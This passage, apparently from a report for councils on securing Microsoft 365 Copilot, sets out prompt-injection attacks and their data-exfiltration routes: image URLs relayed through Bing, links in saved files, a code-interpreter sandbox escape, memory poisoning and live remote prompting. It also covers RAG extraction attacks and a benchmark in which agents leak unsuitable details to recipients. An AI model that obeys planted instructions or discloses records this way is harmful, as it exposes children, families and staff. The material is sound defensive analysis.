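1. Copilot searched the victim's mailbox as instructed and put what it found into the address of an image.
2. The victim's browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it and immediately requested the image.
3. The request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the list of permitted sites. Bing's image search fetched the address inside the request, which belonged to the attacker.
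4. Copilot finished its answer, and a safeguard converted the image code into harmless text. The data had already gone.

The safeguard worked as Microsoft designed it, but it ran too late. Taler advises developers to make output safe at the moment the browser displays it. This attack needed all three weaknesses, so fixing any one would have stopped it.

SearchLeak needed the user to click a link, but it let the attacker choose what Copilot searched for. Taler lists the possible targets as emails, meeting details and any SharePoint or OneDrive files that the user could open and Copilot had indexed. The demonstration took only an email's subject line, but that can be valuable because many services put sign-in codes there. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that these codes often stay valid for several minutes, long enough for an attacker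 to use one on another account.

### ReLeak: three ways out of the same inbox

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the EchoLeak team became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the team published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Simonovich (2026) describes in *ReLeak*. All three began with an email that the victim never had to open. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the email's instructions resembled legitimate requests and got past the same kind of filter that EchoLeak had evaded.

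The first attack sent data out in the address of an image, which Bing then fetched. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, likens it to SearchLeak, which used a similar channel but needed at least one click.

In the second, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in its address, and saved it to the victim's OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's servers processed the file and followed the link. In Cato's tests this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file, so an officer could not have stopped the leak by closing the chat.

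The third attack used the code interpreter, the part of Copilot that runs Python programs. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic could enter or leave the interpreter's sandbox, but Cato's researchers got code inside it to send data directly to an outside server. A council that had quoted that documentation in a risk assessment would have wrongly recorded that data could not leave this way. The same interpreter is available to agents that organisations build in Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, although Antipov reports no confirmation that the flaw affected them.

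According to Antipov, Cato's researchers found the weaknesses by directing AI agents that generated test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next round of tests. Criminals can automate the same trial and error, which may make such discoveries more common.

### The cases compared

Each publicly catalogued flaw gets a CVE number, and most also get a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

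| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2026-42824 | CVE-2026-124115 (image), CVE-2026-124132 (file), CVE-2026-78501 (code) |
| Disclosed | June 2025 | June 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| Entry point | Email | Link to Copilot's search page | Email |
| What the user had to do | Ask Copilot a question | Click the link | Ask Copilot a question |
| Data within reach | Chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched | Mail, calendar and indexed files the user could open | Confidential data the user could open |
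| Exit | Image, relayed by Teams | Image, relayed by Bing | Image relayed by Bing; link in a saved file; code |
| Severity score | 9.3 or 7.5 | 6.5 or 7.5 | 8.6 for the code flaw, raised from 7.4 |
| Fix, on Microsoft's servers | May 2025 | By 4 June 2026 | Code 17 September, file 11 November, image 15 November 2026 |
| Known victims | None | None | None |

In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) matches each ReLeak fix to its flaw and adds that two of the three CVE records were still unpublished when the news came out. The image and file flaws therefore had no confirmed public score.

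The two SearchLeak scores differ over one question, whether the attack needs the victim to do something. CVSS adds a value for impact to a value for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, and rounds up to the next tenth. Microsoft counted the click:

3.595 + 2.835 = 6.43, rounded up to 6.5

The US National Vulnerability Database did not:

3.595 + 3.887 = 7.48, rounded up to 7.5

The change history in the vulnerability tracker's entry *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) records an assessment on 8 June, four days after Microsoft's, that lists no user interaction as required, although The Next Web disputes that the higher score exists. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* also attributes the gap between the scores to user interaction. Microsoft's lower score is more accurate on this point, since SearchLeak did need a click.

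EchoLeak also has two severity scores. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives Microsoft's score of 9.3, which assumes that the damage spreads beyond the faulty component and includes a small risk of altered data. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists 7.5, from an assessment that assumes neither. On the second set of scores, EchoLeak and SearchLeak are equally severe, although only one of them needed a click. None of these scores reflects whose data is at stake. A mailbox of lunch orders would get the same score as one of child protection reports, so a council has to adjust for the sensitivity of its data itself.

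### Stored memory as a lasting foothold

EchoLeak's email worked only when Copilot happened to retrieve it. An attacker can avoid that uncertainty with memory poisoning, which means getting an instruction stored in the assistant's memory. Some assistants keep notes between conversations, for example that a user prefers short answers, and add them to the text the model reads in later chats.

Varonis demonstrated this in August 2026 with an attack called CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301). TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that the attack used malicious links and persistent memory poisoning to get around Copilot's guardrails and leak sensitive data. Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 35* (2026) gives it a severity score of 8.8 and adds that the planted prompt ran automatically. Microsoft has since patched the flaw on its own servers. Both sources call the product only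 Microsoft Copilot, which can also mean the consumer assistant, so CoSnitch is better evidence about assistants with memory in general than about the version a council runs.

Suppose a social worker in the children's services team clicks such a link on Monday, and the assistant stores an instruction to add a certain image to future answers. On Thursday the social worker starts a new chat about a different family. The assistant loads the instruction along with the genuine preferences, and its answer leaks that family's details. Deleting Monday's message makes no difference, because the instruction is now in the assistant's memory. Patching the original weakness would not necessarily remove instructions an attacker had already planted. Someone would have to inspect the memory and clear it, and few officers are likely to know the memory exists.

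### How the stages join up

CoSnitch combined a way in, a way to persist and a way to send data out. Ben Nassi, Bruce Schneier and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that prompt injection attacks have grown into multi-step campaigns resembling malware, and they call the hostile prompts "promptware". The stages they describe include initial access, through the injection; privilege escalation, in which the attacker gets the model past its safety training; persistence, through poisoned memory or poisoned stored documents; and lateral movement, in which the attack spreads to other users or systems. In the final stage, the attacker steals data or carries out the campaign's other aims.

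EchoLeak skipped several of these stages and went almost directly from access to theft. The attack was limited because the researchers had to write every instruction in advance, without knowing what the mailbox contained. Two later demonstrations removed that limit.

In August 2026 the data security company Rubrik published ChatMate, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes how a user who asks Copilot about a malicious document gives an unseen attacker a live connection to the chat. The attacker can then send prompts, read the replies and decide what to ask next, which Lahav calls remote prompt execution. *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Knight, 2026) reports that a single Word document was enough to break out of Copilot's sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Another demonstration targeted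 Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that can load reusable packages of instructions called Skills. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* reports that a malicious Skill fetched commands from an attacker's server and sent back Outlook mail, SharePoint files and chat history.

With a live connection, an attacker who broke into the children's services assistant could ask which cases mention a particular father, then which foster carers appear in those cases, and then where those carers live. Each question would look much like one a social worker might ask.

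For the simplest kind of attack, the chance that one planted email leads to a theft is the product of three probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous step succeeded:

P(theft) = P(selected) × P(obeyed) × P(sent)

If a malicious email has a 30% chance of being selected during a month's work, the model obeys it 5% of the time and an exit works 80% of the time, the chance of theft is 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 1.2%. These figures are invented, but the formula helps explain why each stage matters. Poisoned memory can push the chance of selection close to 100% in every later conversation. A live connection lets the attacker rephrase a request that the model has refused, which raises the chance that the model obeys. If the council or its supplier has closed every exit, the chance of theft is zero regardless of the other two probabilities, but it is difficult to know that every exit is closed.

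### How far the demonstrations can be trusted

Companies that sell security products reported all the attacks on Copilot described here. Ravia's account of EchoLeak ends by recommending Aim's own guardrails, and these firms gain publicity when a flaw has an alarming name and a severe rating. Like Reco, they also choose which results to publish. These cases do not show that Copilot is weaker than its rivals, because researchers have good reason to concentrate on a product that so many organisations use.

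There is little doubt that the flaws are real, because Microsoft issued CVE numbers for EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak and changed its service in response. It is much less clear how well the attacks would work against an ordinary mailbox, since neither Ravia nor Taler gives a success rate and a demonstration requires only one success.

Nobody has reported a victim of EchoLeak or SearchLeak. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak in a real attack, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. For SearchLeak, The Hacker News's *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026) stresses that Varonis presented a proof of concept. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* also reports no active exploitation, but it cites The Hacker News as its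 source, so it adds little independent confirmation. The vulnerability tracker flags a public exploit for SearchLeak on the code-sharing site GitHub, but the linked project is, by its own description, an archive of technology news digests.

This absence of victims is somewhat reassuring, because Microsoft runs the servers involved and is better placed than anyone to search for signs of an attack. A customer would have much less evidence to examine, since EchoLeak kept its email out of Copilot's list of sources and SearchLeak's last request came from Bing instead of the victim's computer. A council may therefore be unable to detect a theft.

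Microsoft says it has dealt with these flaws and that customers need do nothing. Its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates SearchLeak critical, records no exploitation, describes the flaw as fully mitigated and says the notice was published for transparency. Its *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, on a separate flaw, also requires no customer action. Central repair helps councils, many of which struggle to keep their own software up to date, because every customer gets the fix without installing anything, but it also leaves them dependent on Microsoft's timetable. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, so the Bing exit stayed open for at least 87 days after Microsoft learned of it, and councils using the product could not have known to switch anything off.

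The strongest reason for concern is that similar weaknesses returned after Microsoft fixed earlier ones. EchoLeak sent data out through an image relayed by a trusted Microsoft service, and Microsoft fixed it in May 2025. Ravia afterwards published a list of permitted sites that already included Bing, which Varonis used as a relay a year later. Microsoft announced the SearchLeak fix on 4 June 2026, and within 11 weeks Cato had reported another attack that sent data out through Bing. Entry points also recurred. Taler's Reprompt attack used instructions in a link against the personal version of Copilot. Microsoft patched it in January 2026, and Taler was surprised to find that the technique also worked on the enterprise version.

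Each repair may well have closed the specific route it was meant to close, forcing attackers to find another. That would be a good result for an ordinary software bug, but it is less reassuring when the model still follows planted text and the product keeps gaining features. Faisal observes that rendering images, writing files and running code each created a new route for data to leave. A year after EchoLeak, Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made". Cato has a commercial interest in saying so, but the dates of Microsoft's repairs support the complaint.

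ReLeak also affects the count of routes into and out of the children's services assistant. After the council restricted the other outbound channels, email seemed to be the only exit, which left five routes. If the assistant can still save reports to the team's private folder, and the supplier's servers follow links in saved files, there is a second exit and the count returns to 5 × 2 = 10. The council would not have changed any setting, and the second exit would not appear in its list of the assistant's tools.

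## Which records an assistant may show to whom

In most of the attacks on Copilot, the attacker could reach only the records that the deceived user could open. The same limit applies to officers' everyday questions. Councils set it with access control lists, which specify the people or groups who may open a given file.

### Searching only what the officer may open

John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports Microsoft's assurance that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows people only organisational data they already have permission to view. To keep such a promise, an assistant has to search differently for each person. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on assistants that use retrieval, write the usual similarity search, for a query q, a collection of documents D and the k best matches, as:

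R(q, D) = Top-k of similarity(q, d), for all d in D

Nothing in this rule refers to the person asking. A parking officer and the director of children's services would get the same passages. Permission-filtered retrieval returns only passages that the person asking is already allowed to open. It adds the user, u, and ranks only the documents whose access control list, ACL(d), includes them:

R(u, q, D) = Top-k of similarity(q, d), for all d in D where u ∈ ACL(d)

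Developers can filter documents by the officer's permissions before or after the search. If they filter first, the engine ranks only what the officer may open and returns five passages as long as five exist. If they filter afterwards, the engine ranks the whole collection and then discards whatever the officer may not see, which can leave nothing. Suppose an officer may open a tenth of the council's documents, and these are scattered at random through the ranking. On average, only half a passage in the top five remains after filtering, and the chance that none remains is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In that case, the officer would conclude that the council holds nothing on the subject. Developers can compensate by fetching the top 100 passages and filtering those, but this makes the search somewhat slower.

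Late filtering also makes leaks more likely, because restricted passages may pass through ranking software, temporary stores and error logs before the filter removes them. Even a message such as "three results hidden" can reveal confidential information if the query was a neighbour's name and the word "safeguarding". The worst place for the filter is after the model has read the passages, because the council is then relying on the model not to disclose them.

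Filtering first also has a drawback. Checking every document's original access list for each question would take too long, so the engine usually keeps a copy of each list beside the passages, and these copies go out of date. A careful design therefore filters on the copied lists, then checks the few selected passages against the source system just before the model reads them.

### Old copies and borrowed identities

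The filter gives the right answer only if it has the current list, the current document and the right person.

If the index copies permissions overnight, its copy can be most of a day old. Suppose a manager removes a social worker from a case at nine in the morning because the father turns out to be the worker's relative. The worker immediately loses access to the case file, but the assistant can go on quoting it to them until the next update. Copying can also lose detail. Some case systems let a manager bar one named worker from a file that the rest of the team can open. An index that records only which groups have access would miss that exception, even after an update.

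The index also holds its own copy of the text. When an officer removes a foster carer's address from a report, the old passage may stay searchable until the engine processes the file again. A deleted file can stay searchable in the same way. In 2024 RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested this kind of failure on Copilot for Microsoft 365. Tran and colleagues describe the assistant as exposing content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted, and they class this as confused-deputy behaviour. Microsoft has changed the product a lot since 2024, so the test is weak evidence about Copilot today. A council can easily repeat the test by deleting an invented file and asking about it every day until the assistant no longer finds it.

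The software that connects an assistant to a case system often signs in with a single service account that can open every case, because passing on each officer's identity takes more work. The filter then checks the account's permissions instead of the officer's. Its condition becomes s ∈ ACL(d), where s is the service account. This is true of every document, so the filter runs without error and removes nothing. In the invented children's services team, a temporary worker with 12 cases could ask about all 900. The connector should pass on the officer's own identity, and if the case system can't accept it, the council has a good reason not to connect the assistant to that system.

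An assistant's answer is also a copy of any record it quotes. NHS England's guidance for health and care organisations, *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, says that Copilot stores prompts and responses in the user's mailbox. A social worker who loses access to a case may therefore still have every answer that quoted it.

### Correct permissions that are too wide

An assistant can follow every access list and still show people things they should not see. John's article begins with a comedy sketch in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her quarterly goals. Copilot finds a restructuring plan marked "Don't Share" and advises her to plan around losing her job in February. Brenda had permission to open the plan, so Copilot had not malfunctioned.

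Permissions become too wide through everyday shortcuts and neglect. For example, an officer in a hurry might share a folder with all staff so that one colleague can open it from home, and nobody changes it back. John mentions sites open to the whole company, public links and group access that nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in a Copilot rollout.

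These permissions did little harm while the files were hard to find. To read a list of families waiting for a foster placement, an officer had to know or guess that the list existed, find the right site and open file after file. An assistant does the whole search in one query. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, told John that organisations had relied on the difficulty of searching to deter curious staff, and that agents don't get tired or frustrated.

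SharePoint's search box had already exposed the files before Copilot arrived, so the remedy is to correct the permissions. But an assistant makes the exposure worse. It can match a question to a file by meaning, so the officer need not guess the words in it, and it quotes the contents instead of listing a file name. It can also bring up a file in answer to a question about something else, as in Brenda's case, so an officer can read a colleague's grievance by accident.

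How often this happens is unclear. Bargury says Zenity has seen many cases of agents revealing important information to the wrong employees, but John gives no count, and Zenity benefits from concern about such leaks. Patient Safety Learning's *Copilot has arrived in the NHS* includes a health worker's account of logging in to Copilot and finding HR folders, letters to patients about things that had gone wrong in their care, and files with sensitive patient information. The worker closed Copilot at once and wrote to the information governance team. This is one person's experience, and the worker may have had legitimate access to some of the files.

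NHS England warns in its guidance that Copilot may show staff data that they have access to but should not, or did not know they could open. A working group that included the ICO reviewed the guidance. Many NHS organisations share one Microsoft tenant, so if a hospital trust leaves a file public there, staff at another organisation may be able to find it through Copilot. Councils that share IT services with a neighbour should find out whose staff can open a file shared with "everyone".

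### Repairing access

The first step is to find the widest permissions, such as sites open to all staff, links that work for anyone who has them and groups with hundreds of members. An IT team can list these, but usually only staff in the service that owns a folder know who needs it. Microsoft publishes a plan for this clean-up. A council with 20 years of shared folders will need more than a month to finish it, so it makes sense to begin with children's services, adult social care, housing and HR.

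Meanwhile, the council can hide the most sensitive sites from the assistant. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recommends doing this with Restricted Content Discovery, a SharePoint setting included with Microsoft 365 Copilot licences. Hiding a site doesn't remove anyone's access to it, so the review still has to cover it.

Case systems should stay out of general search. NHS England says that Microsoft 365 is not a clinical system and that Copilot agents should not access patient records or triage systems, even where they can connect to other local software. The equivalent for a council would be to keep its social care and benefits systems separate from the office assistant. This separation does not protect copies that people make of the records. NHS England points out that there may be emails about patients in Outlook, lists of people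 receiving care in Excel and letters from consultants in Word. A social worker's mailbox is likely to contain similar material. Organisations have to move anything that Copilot should not read.

Permissions also need to end when a job does. An officer who has held four posts in ten years may have four sets of permissions, and the assistant searches everything they cover. Role-based access control avoids this by attaching permissions to the post, so a social worker who transfers to housing loses access to the children's files on the day of the move. NHS England also asks for regular audits of access and retention, because an assistant can't quote a record that the organisation deleted on schedule. It tells staff to report an information incident if they can see data they don't need. These reports also help a council find permissions that the review missed.

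### Who may receive an answer

Permission-filtered retrieval checks the person who asks. Officers then send the answer to other people, and the filter knows nothing about them.

Suppose the social worker in the children's services team asks for a briefing on one child, and the assistant draws on three files with these access lists:

- assessment: social worker, team manager, school liaison officer, solicitor
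- placement record: social worker, team manager, placements officer
- legal advice: social worker, team manager, solicitor

The social worker can open all three, so the search is correct. The briefing may safely go only to people who could have opened all three themselves. The permitted audience is therefore the intersection of the lists:

Audience = ACL(assessment) ∩ ACL(placement record) ∩ ACL(legal advice) = {social worker, team manager}

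Five people appear on at least one list, but three of them are not allowed to see the briefing. The solicitor can open two of the files but not the third, which gives the foster carers' address. If the assistant saves the briefing in the team's shared folder, everyone with access to the folder can read it, even if the original lists exclude them.

The rule also covers what readers can work out by combining files. One file might give a child's school and another the street of the placement, which together identify the foster home. Anyone who is allowed to open both files could already have made the connection.

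To apply the rule, the assistant must track every passage the model read, because an answer can draw on a file without linking to it. The permitted audience also shrinks quickly as sources are added. In a department of 40 where each file is open to a random 70% of staff, an answer that draws on three files can be shown to about 14 people, and an answer that draws on ten can be shown to only about one. Real access lists overlap more because the same people tend to work on the same cases, but a long briefing from many sources may still have almost no permitted readers. An officer who needs to send one will be tempted to ignore the rule. It is better to limit the sources before the assistant writes, by searching only files that both the sender and the recipient may open.

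Microsoft 365 has a partial substitute in sensitivity labels, which are tags such as "Confidential" on a file or email that other controls can act on. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that since a release on 1 July 2026, files Copilot generates have inherited the highest label among the data it used. Kusenberg, an IT consultant, asked Copilot to turn a conversation about an invented company takeover into a Word report, and the report was automatically labelled "Highly Confidential". This prevents a secret file from being turned into an unlabelled summary. But a label records how sensitive a document is, and two documents with the same label can have different permitted readers. If all three of the child's files were "Confidential", the briefing would be too, and the label alone would not keep it from the solicitor.

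Councils routinely write to parents, schools and landlords, but these recipients usually aren't on any access list, so under the strict rule an assistant could never help write to them. Someone has to judge which facts are appropriate for the recipient, and an agent that writes and sends the letter makes that judgement itself.

### CI-Work: whether agents judge the recipient correctly

In April 2026 researchers at Huazhong University and Microsoft published a test of that judgement, *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026). It builds on contextual integrity, the theory that whether sharing information is proper depends on who sends what to whom, about whom and on what terms. A social worker may properly tell a paediatrician about a child's injury, but telling the child's football coach the same thing would be a breach.

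The researchers wrote 125 workplace tasks, such as sending a colleague feedback or updating a client, in which an agent searches a user's emails, chats and documents and then writes to someone. The tasks fall equally into five directions: up to a manager, down to staff, across to a peer, diagonally to another part of the organisation and out to an external contact. In each, the agent comes across four items the recipient needs and four that are relevant to the subject but unsuitable for the recipient. Another model, GPT-5.2, produced the simulated documents and judged which items each final message disclosed. Fu and colleagues report three rates:

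- leakage: the share of unsuitable items that the agent disclosed
- violation: the share of tasks in which it disclosed at least one
- conveyance: the share of needed items that it passed on

They tested nine models, including these six:

| Model | Leakage | Violation | Conveyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
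| Kimi-K2 | 14.6% | 31.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 22.0% | 42.6% | 87.7% |
| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% |

GPT-5 disclosed at least one unsuitable item in more than a quarter of tasks, and its leakage rate implies that it disclosed an average of about 1.6 of the four unsuitable items in those tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the best privacy figures largely because it shared little information of any kind, including barely half of what recipients needed. Combinations of model and direction that conveyed more also tended to leak more, though the correlation was moderate (0.40) and some combinations did well on both measures.

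Messages to managers contained more violations than messages to junior staff, and external messages generally leaked less than internal ones. GPT-5's violation rate was 36% for messages to managers, 24% for messages to junior staff and 17% for external messages. Each figure is based on about 25 tasks, so small differences mean little. The pattern suggests that models are more careful with outsiders. A council would still find a violation in one of every six external letters hard to accept, since its worst disclosures are often to people outside.

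Longer documents made GPT-5 convey more of the needed information but also leak more. When the researchers raised the number of items from one of each kind to 12 of each, 24 in total, violations rose steadily and the share of needed items conveyed fell. A long-running social care case has far more than 24 relevant documents.

GPT-5 also committed substantially more violations when asked to be thorough and concrete, the kind of request officers make every day. A second kind of pressure nearly doubled the violation rate, but that result is less convincing because, in the example Fu and colleagues publish, the user explicitly tells the agent to mention that the recipient's promotion may be delayed. An agent that does so is obeying its user, so the fault is at least partly the user's.

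The usual remedies helped only a little. Among three versions of GPT-4.1, the larger ones conveyed more information but also leaked more. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason barely changed its results. A general instruction to withhold sensitive information cut violations to 21.3%, but it also cut conveyance to 81.0%. An instruction to first consider the relationship between sender and recipient resulted in 22.1% violations and 84.9% conveyance, a slightly better trade-off.

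The researchers put four traps in every task, so these rates do not predict how many ordinary emails would breach confidence. The test also used invented companies rather than councils, and its newest OpenAI model, GPT-5, dates from 2025. Later models may do better, although the GPT-4.1 result is a reason not to assume so. Three human annotators checked the automated judge's scoring on a sample of 25 tasks. In 38 of the 43 cases where the judge disagreed with their majority, it had missed a disclosure that they saw, so Fu and colleagues describe their leakage rates as a lower bound. Among other defences, they recommend filtering by role so that the model receives less information that it would have to withhold.

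### Labels and the rules that read them

Sensitivity labels can keep text from the model without relying on its judgement. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises administrators to check which usage rights the label grants and whether a data loss prevention (DLP) rule covers Copilot before they tell the legal team that Copilot can't read a library. If no rule acts on the label, Copilot can still summarise a file marked "Highly Confidential".

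A simple rule that works is to bar Copilot from processing any email or document with a certain label. Office365ITPros describes a test in which the tester sent an email labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of its sensitivity. The rule worked, although the reply still confirmed that such an email existed. Bertram lists citations, titles and files that users upload themselves among the things that still get past such a rule.

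The NHS uses such a scheme nationally. The *M365 Copilot Technical Readiness Guide* for its shared system, NHS.net Connect, lists four labels: General, Corporate, Official and Official Sensitive. Only "Official Sensitive" blocks Copilot. Yet the guide's definition of "Official" includes items with personally identifiable data, so a member of staff can correctly give a list of patients that label and leave it open to Copilot. An email also needs the "Official Sensitive" label to protect an attachment that already has that label. The *M365 Copilot FAQs* for the same system tell staff that they can block Copilot from a file by applying the label, so much of the protection depends on whoever saves the document.

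Old and unlabelled material is harder to cover. When Microsoft extended these rules to labelled emails in 2025, it included only emails sent on or after 1 January of that year. If officers had labelled 80% of a council's confidential emails, and 60% of the labelled ones were sent on or after that date, the rules would cover 48% of the confidential emails. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date for a further control, which would keep unlabelled sensitive files and emails out of Copilot Cowork's answers. It will work only on material that software has already classified as sensitive.

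### CW1226324: when the rule stopped working

In early 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even where customers had correctly set up a data loss prevention (DLP) rule to exclude them. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and attributed it to a "code issue".

Microsoft dates the problem from 21 January. Office365ITPros says customers first reported it that day, but The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* considers it unclear whether the date marks the first report or the update that broke the rule, so the fault may have begun earlier. Microsoft logged it on 3 February, found the cause and began to deploy a fix within three hours. Its first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages". The Stack suggests that this mild wording is why the fault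 went largely unnoticed for two weeks, until the news site BleepingComputer reported it. A fuller notice, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft 365's buggy Copilot 'Chat' has been summarizing confidential emails*, acknowledged both the labels and the DLP policy. On 20 February, 30 days after the first known date, the fix had reached most but not all affected customers, according to TechInformed. The public record of the incident did not include the number of customers or emails affected.

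The inbox appears to have stayed protected, but a reply often contains the message it answers. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* assumes that Copilot could read whole threads in the affected folders. If so, Copilot could have read a paediatrician's confidential email once the social worker had replied to it.

Microsoft told ITPro, in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is plausible, since users had written the emails, which were in their own Sent Items and Drafts folders, but Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside organisations or left them. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies had "remained intact", which can be true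 only in the sense that customers' settings had not changed, because those settings had no effect on the two folders.

The failure mattered even if only the email's author saw each summary. An organisation blocks Copilot from confidential emails partly so that their contents don't end up in what the author writes for other people. During the fault, an officer who asked Copilot to draft a progress update to a school could have received a draft containing a sentence from a confidential email. A planted instruction that reached the same chat could also have made Copilot use those emails.

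The NHS in England posted Microsoft's notice on a support dashboard for its staff, which suggested that the NHS was affected. GMX's *Microsoft acknowledges its AI-powered workplace assistant mistakenly accessed and summarised confidential emails* reports that the NHS told the BBC that any drafts or sent emails Copilot processed would stay with the people who wrote them, and that no patient information had been exposed. UNB's *Copilot error* reports the same assurance, but both seem to rely on the same statement, so they do not confirm each other. The assurance concerns who saw the emails, and Copilot may still have processed emails about patients that staff had labelled to prevent this. In June, NHS England still began giving 505,000 staff access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, after a trial with 30,000 people reported savings of 43 minutes a day, according to *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365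 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026).

Tony Redmond, who runs the ebook series behind Office365ITPros, told The Stack that the bug did not make labels or DLP bad controls. Harry Mylonas, a specialist in cloud governance, was harsher in the same article, saying that "your security is only as strong as the provider's latest code push". Both are right. Labels kept Copilot out of most folders, and a council without them would have had no such protection anywhere. But Microsoft supplied the label, the rule, the assistant and the notice that the rule had failed. Two controls that each fail 1% of the time will fail together 0.01% of the time if their failures are independent, but one faulty update can disable several controls from the same supplier at once. Keeping child protection files in a separate case system gives a council some of that independence. Buying a second product to control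 Copilot might do so too, though it will have bugs of its own.

A council can also test the rule itself. The tester at Office365ITPros learned from a reader's comment that the site's own Microsoft tenant was on the affected list, and Microsoft had repaired it by the time of the test. If a specialist in the product can miss the fault, a busy council probably will too, unless someone checks for it regularly. The Project Bunny test takes a few minutes. An IT officer could put an invented, labelled email in each of the Inbox, Sent Items and Drafts folders of a test account, then ask Copilot about each one every week. This weekly test would have caught the fault by 28 January, six days before Microsoft's first alert. Office365ITPros points out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so Microsoft could easily have checked that folder before release.

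## Recovering personal data by questioning an index or a model

Someone may be able to get personal data out of an AI assistant by asking it the right questions, without planting an email or stealing a password. How much they can learn depends on where the data is stored.

Most office assistants search an index, which holds a copy of each passage with its embedding. Personal data can also end up in a model's parameters if a council or its supplier fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on their own examples. A council might fine-tune a model on old case notes so that it drafts assessments in the house style.

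An index stores each passage separately, so access control lists can limit which passages each user retrieves. These lists can't divide up a model's parameters in the same way, and every user draws on all of the parameters. If the children's services team fine-tuned a model on its 900 cases, a temporary worker with access to only 12 of them could in principle get details of the other 888 from the model.

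### Getting an index to repeat its contents

In an extraction attack, someone tries to get an assistant to copy out stored passages. Each answer draws on only a few passages, so the attacker has to keep finding questions that retrieve new ones. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates this. The program takes a passage it has already obtained and swaps words in it until the result is very different from anything it has asked before. It then sends the altered text as its next question, with an instruction to copy out whatever the search retrieves.

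The researchers tried this on five systems that each held 1,000 documents, with a limit of 1,000 or 2,000 questions. Depending on the system, the program recovered 68.5% to 96.9% of the documents. It took 208 to 997 questions to recover half of them. A document counted as recovered if the stolen text overlapped enough with the original, so some copies were imperfect. When a moderation model checked every question and answer, the program still recovered 50.7% to 96.3% of the documents.

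The attack needs only the assistant's answers, so a resident could try it on a council chatbot. They would gain nothing if the chatbot searches only public web pages. The attack becomes dangerous if the council connects the chatbot to case records through a service account that can open everything. Where permission filtering works, an attacker can extract only what they could have opened anyway.

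These recovery rates probably overstate the threat to a current product. All five systems ran on small open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The copying instruction is also a direct prompt injection, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted nearly all of those in OpenAI's own tests. At the best rate in the experiment, about one question per document, copying out an index of 100,000 documents would take about 100,000 questions. Someone looking for records on a single family would need far fewer.

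An attacker can also extract personal data without telling the model to copy it, since a paraphrase of a placement record can reveal a foster home as well as a copy can. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compares six extraction attacks and four defences on four collections, including patients' questions to doctors and the Enron emails. Five of the attacks told the model to repeat what it had retrieved, and a second model that screened questions for malicious intent blocked most of them. This screening failed against the sixth attack, IKEA, which asks ordinary-looking questions and collects paraphrases.

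The best defence in the benchmark was a similarity threshold, which discards any passage that does not match the question closely enough. It works because questions designed to explore an index often do not resemble anything in it. IKEA's questions matched better and got past moderate thresholds. A minimum score of 0.5 or more stopped nearly every attack, but it also made the search miss much of what genuine users needed. Qi and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini copied retrieved text more faithfully than two small open models, because they were better at following instructions.

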